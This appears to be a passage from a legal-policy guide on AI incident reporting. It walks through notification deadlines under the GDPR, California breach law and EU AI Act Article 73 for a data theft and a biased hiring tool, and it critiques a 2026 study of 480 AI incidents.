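Suppose the log vendor discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that someone has copied 30 days of the assistant's conversations with shoppers who live in France and California.

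| Time | Who tells whom | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | Log vendor tells the developer | GDPR: without undue delay. California: immediately, if its law covers the data |
| Tuesday 15:00 | Developer tells each retailer | The same rules, and the developer's 24-hour promise in its contracts |
| Friday 15:00 at the latest | Retailer tells the French privacy authority | GDPR: 72 hours |
| As soon as possible | Retailer tells French shoppers if the risk to them is high | GDPR |
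| Within 30 days of Tuesday | Retailer tells the Californians whose covered data was stolen | California's breach law |

The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, considers a controller aware of a breach once its processor has reported it. The retailer's 72 hours therefore start on Tuesday afternoon, and the authority may learn of the theft 102 hours after the vendor discovered it without the retailer missing its deadline. The vendor's 24 hours are harder to defend, since California law calls for immediate notice. The retailer can report what it knows to the authority by Friday and add the rest in stages.

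California's law covers only certain data, such as a name together with a driver's licence number, or an email address together with its password. Names and order histories are not enough. The developer therefore has to search the stolen conversations to find which shoppers must receive a notice, such as anyone who typed an email address and password into the chat. This is another reason for the developer to keep its own copy of whatever it sends to vendors.

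The theft does not trigger the AI Act's high-risk rules, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Any bank among the developer's customers also has to decide whether the theft is a major incident under DORA. The bank should not wait for the developer's full investigation, because the deadline may be the next morning.

### A silent drop in quality

If a supplier's update only makes the assistant misstate the returns period, none of the laws in the table requires the supplier to tell the developer, or the developer to tell the retailer or an authority. Nobody has gained access to personal data, the assistant is not high-risk, and a refused return is far below the threshold for a critical safety incident. Any duty to warn would have to come from the contracts.

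The retailer may still have to pay. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong advice about discounted fares that its website's chatbot gave a passenger. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but a retailer that blamed its supplier's model would probably not fare much better. The retailer therefore has a good reason to require its supplier to report wrong answers quickly, even though no regulator requires this.

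The same fault could be a serious incident in the ranking tool. Suppose that in March 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring have started, an unannounced model change makes the tool rank women lower than equally qualified men. If an employer rejects applicants as a result, the rejections probably breach EU law that protects fundamental rights.

An employer that notices this on 1 March has to tell the developer immediately, and then the authorities. The developer has to report as soon as it finds a likely link to its tool, and by 16 March at the latest. Article 73 refers to the developer's awareness and, "where applicable", the deployer's, so the developer should count from the earlier date. The supplier has to provide whatever help the written agreement specifies. If the agreement does not cover details of model changes, the developer may have to file its report without knowing the cause.

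### What 480 incidents can show

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked through reports of real incidents for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept cases from 2020 to 2026. Removing scams, misinformation and other deliberate misuse left 480. A program then searched the reports and their metadata for evidence and rated each applicable provision as met, partly met, not met or impossible to judge.

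There was no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of incidents, and no sign of a report in 82.9% of the incidents that would have needed one under Article 73. Journalists, users, researchers and other outsiders discovered 95% of incidents, while companies discovered only 24 through their own monitoring. The program rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

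That last comparison is the study's main finding, and it is partly circular. The program counted the way an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so companies that discovered incidents through monitoring were bound to score better on monitoring. The difference is statistically significant, but that does not correct the circularity. Mumtaz and colleagues do warn that the group of 24 is small, that its companies may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses incidents that companies found and fixed privately.

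A bigger problem is that Articles 72 and 73 did not apply to anyone before August 2026, so most of these companies could not have violated them. The GDPR applied throughout, but for 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered, the public record had too little information to judge compliance. The headline figure that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment is weak for the same reason. Companies seldom publish these assessments, and a news story about a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to mention one.

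The study also contains little about suppliers. Article 25 is not among the nine provisions it covers. The study treats the third part of NIST's "manage" function as a rule on communication, although in NIST's framework that part covers resources from third parties.

The data does support the narrower conclusion that outsiders find most of the AI failures that become public, and that the public seldom learns what the company was monitoring. In 57.5% of cases, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, usually after the harm had occurred. To find out whether the duties work, researchers would need to see the reports that companies file with regulators and compare similar companies before and after the rules start. They will not be able to do this for high-risk AI in the EU until 2028 at the earliest.

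### Small developers and duplicate reports

Companies that object to these laws complain mostly about the cost for small developers and about having to report the same event several times. For example, if a thief uses a flaw in a small developer's phone app to steal a bank's customer data, the developer must warn the cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours. The bank must notify its financial supervisor in about the same time and the privacy authority within 72 hours. The developer may have only one engineer who understands what happened, and answering three sets of questions takes time that engineer needs to fix the flaw.

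EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus describe a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and the amendment lets more small companies use simplified documentation. The European Commission expected the easier rules to benefit an additional 8,250 companies. Article 73 of the AI Act already limits some duplicate reporting. If the developer of a system for a sensitive use has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission also asked for examples of how these reports interact with other reporting rules.

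These laws also place a fairly light burden on small developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to companies that only build on other people's models, and the AI Act leaves most of their products unregulated. The rules for suppliers can also help small developers negotiate. A ten-person company cannot make a large model supplier sign special terms, but from December 2027 it can point out that both companies risk a fine if they have no written agreement about its high-risk product. It cannot make the same argument for the support assistant.

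The complaint about duplicate reporting is stronger than the complaint about reporting itself. Most of these authorities need the same facts: what happened, when, whom it harmed, and what the company has done about it. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest unified incident reporting across jurisdictions, which would save more work than exempting small companies and would lose no information. Until then, the developer can write one dated record of each incident and copy from it into every form. It should also list in advance which authority each customer has to notify, because a bank with 24 hours to report and a retailer with 72 will both need information from the same engineer.
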